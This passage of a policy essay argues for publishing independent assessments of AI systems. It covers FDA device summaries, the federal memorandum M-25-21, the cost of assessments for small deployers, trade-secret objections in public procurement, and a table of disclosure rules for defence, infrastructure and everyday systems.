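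Many summaries leave out facts that patients would need. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices. Nearly half did not describe the study's design, and about 95 per cent did not report the participants' demographics. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 75 could not tell from such a summary whether the company had tested its device on anyone that old. Hospitals also need to test a system on their own patients, as the sepsis model that disappointed them shows.

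Still, companies have continued to bring AI devices to market under these rules, which suggests they can tolerate compulsory summaries. The agency could improve the summaries by refusing to publish any with blank fields.

US federal agencies follow separate rules when they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Under the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, an agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The assessment includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. An agency can waive a requirement, and De Mooy cites the budget office's tracking of these waivers as a model for frontier AI.

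Each agency publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses, but the memorandum does not require it to publish the full assessments. A person denied a disability payment might learn that AI was involved without seeing what the internal reviewer thought of it. The reviewer may also hesitate to criticise a project that the head of the agency supports. Publishing the reviewer's conclusions would help with both problems. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so the same model could be covered at a benefits office but not in a targeting system.

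Cost is the most serious obstacle to full publication for everyday systems. In Dosewell's imaginary 2027 assessment, two pharmacists graded each of 4,000 answers. At a minute per answer, that would take about 133 hours of pharmacists' time, which a national chain could easily afford but an independent pharmacy with two staff could not. If every deployer needed its own assessment, small ones might abandon useful tools or pay for the cheapest assessment that would pass them. Deployers with similar customers should be able to share a finding. The depth of the assessment should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, so a chatbot that recommends sunscreen needs much less testing than one that advises on insulin.

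### A vendor's secrets and a public buyer

When a public body buys AI, the vendor may object that publishing an assessment would reveal trade secrets. If competitors could copy a vendor's code, instructions or training methods, companies might raise their prices or stop bidding for public contracts.

But the number of dangerous answers a chatbot gives patients is information about the product's effect on the public. A competitor cannot rebuild Dosewell by knowing that it failed 9 of 1,000 questions about children.

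A public buyer needs to settle what it can disclose before it signs a contract. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that federal agencies may withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. An agency that promises confidentiality in the contract may therefore have legal grounds to refuse later public requests for the information. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish performance tests. Oracle adopted such a ban after a test by the computer scientist David DeWitt in the 1980s made its database look slow. No public buyer should accept such a ban for a system that affects people's health or rights.

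Houston's school district scored its teachers with a formula that a private company kept secret, and it could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers could not check their own scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas let their claim of unfair procedure go ahead. The judge reasoned that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

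The same rule would work well for purchasing, where a public body may buy from someone else if a vendor wants to keep its secrets. A small town has little power to negotiate with a large vendor, but a national government could write a standard clause for every public buyer to use. The clause should let the buyer publish the independent finding without the vendor's code and instructions, and let the evaluator decide whether any redaction affects the conclusion.

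The rules for the three settings would then look like this:

| | Defence and security | Infrastructure | Everyday systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Evaluators with security clearances who do not answer to the unit using the system | Independent evaluators and security researchers, working with vendors and operators | Independent evaluators, with a regulator or public buyer setting the standard |
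| What the public gets | The existence, duration and outcome of each assessment; yearly statistics | An early notice where that is safe; the full finding after a fix or a deadline | The full finding before or soon after people start using the system |
| What stays secret | Technical findings that would help an enemy | Technical details until operators can protect themselves; vulnerable sites | Code, instructions and some test questions |
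| Who checks the secrecy | Inspectors general and congressional committees | A regulator or coordinating agency | The evaluator, and courts if someone objects |
| Hardest objection | Outsiders cannot verify an outcome when the evidence is classified | Attackers with AI may find a flaw from a brief notice, or use it before small operators install the fix | Small deployers may be unable to afford a meaningful assessment |
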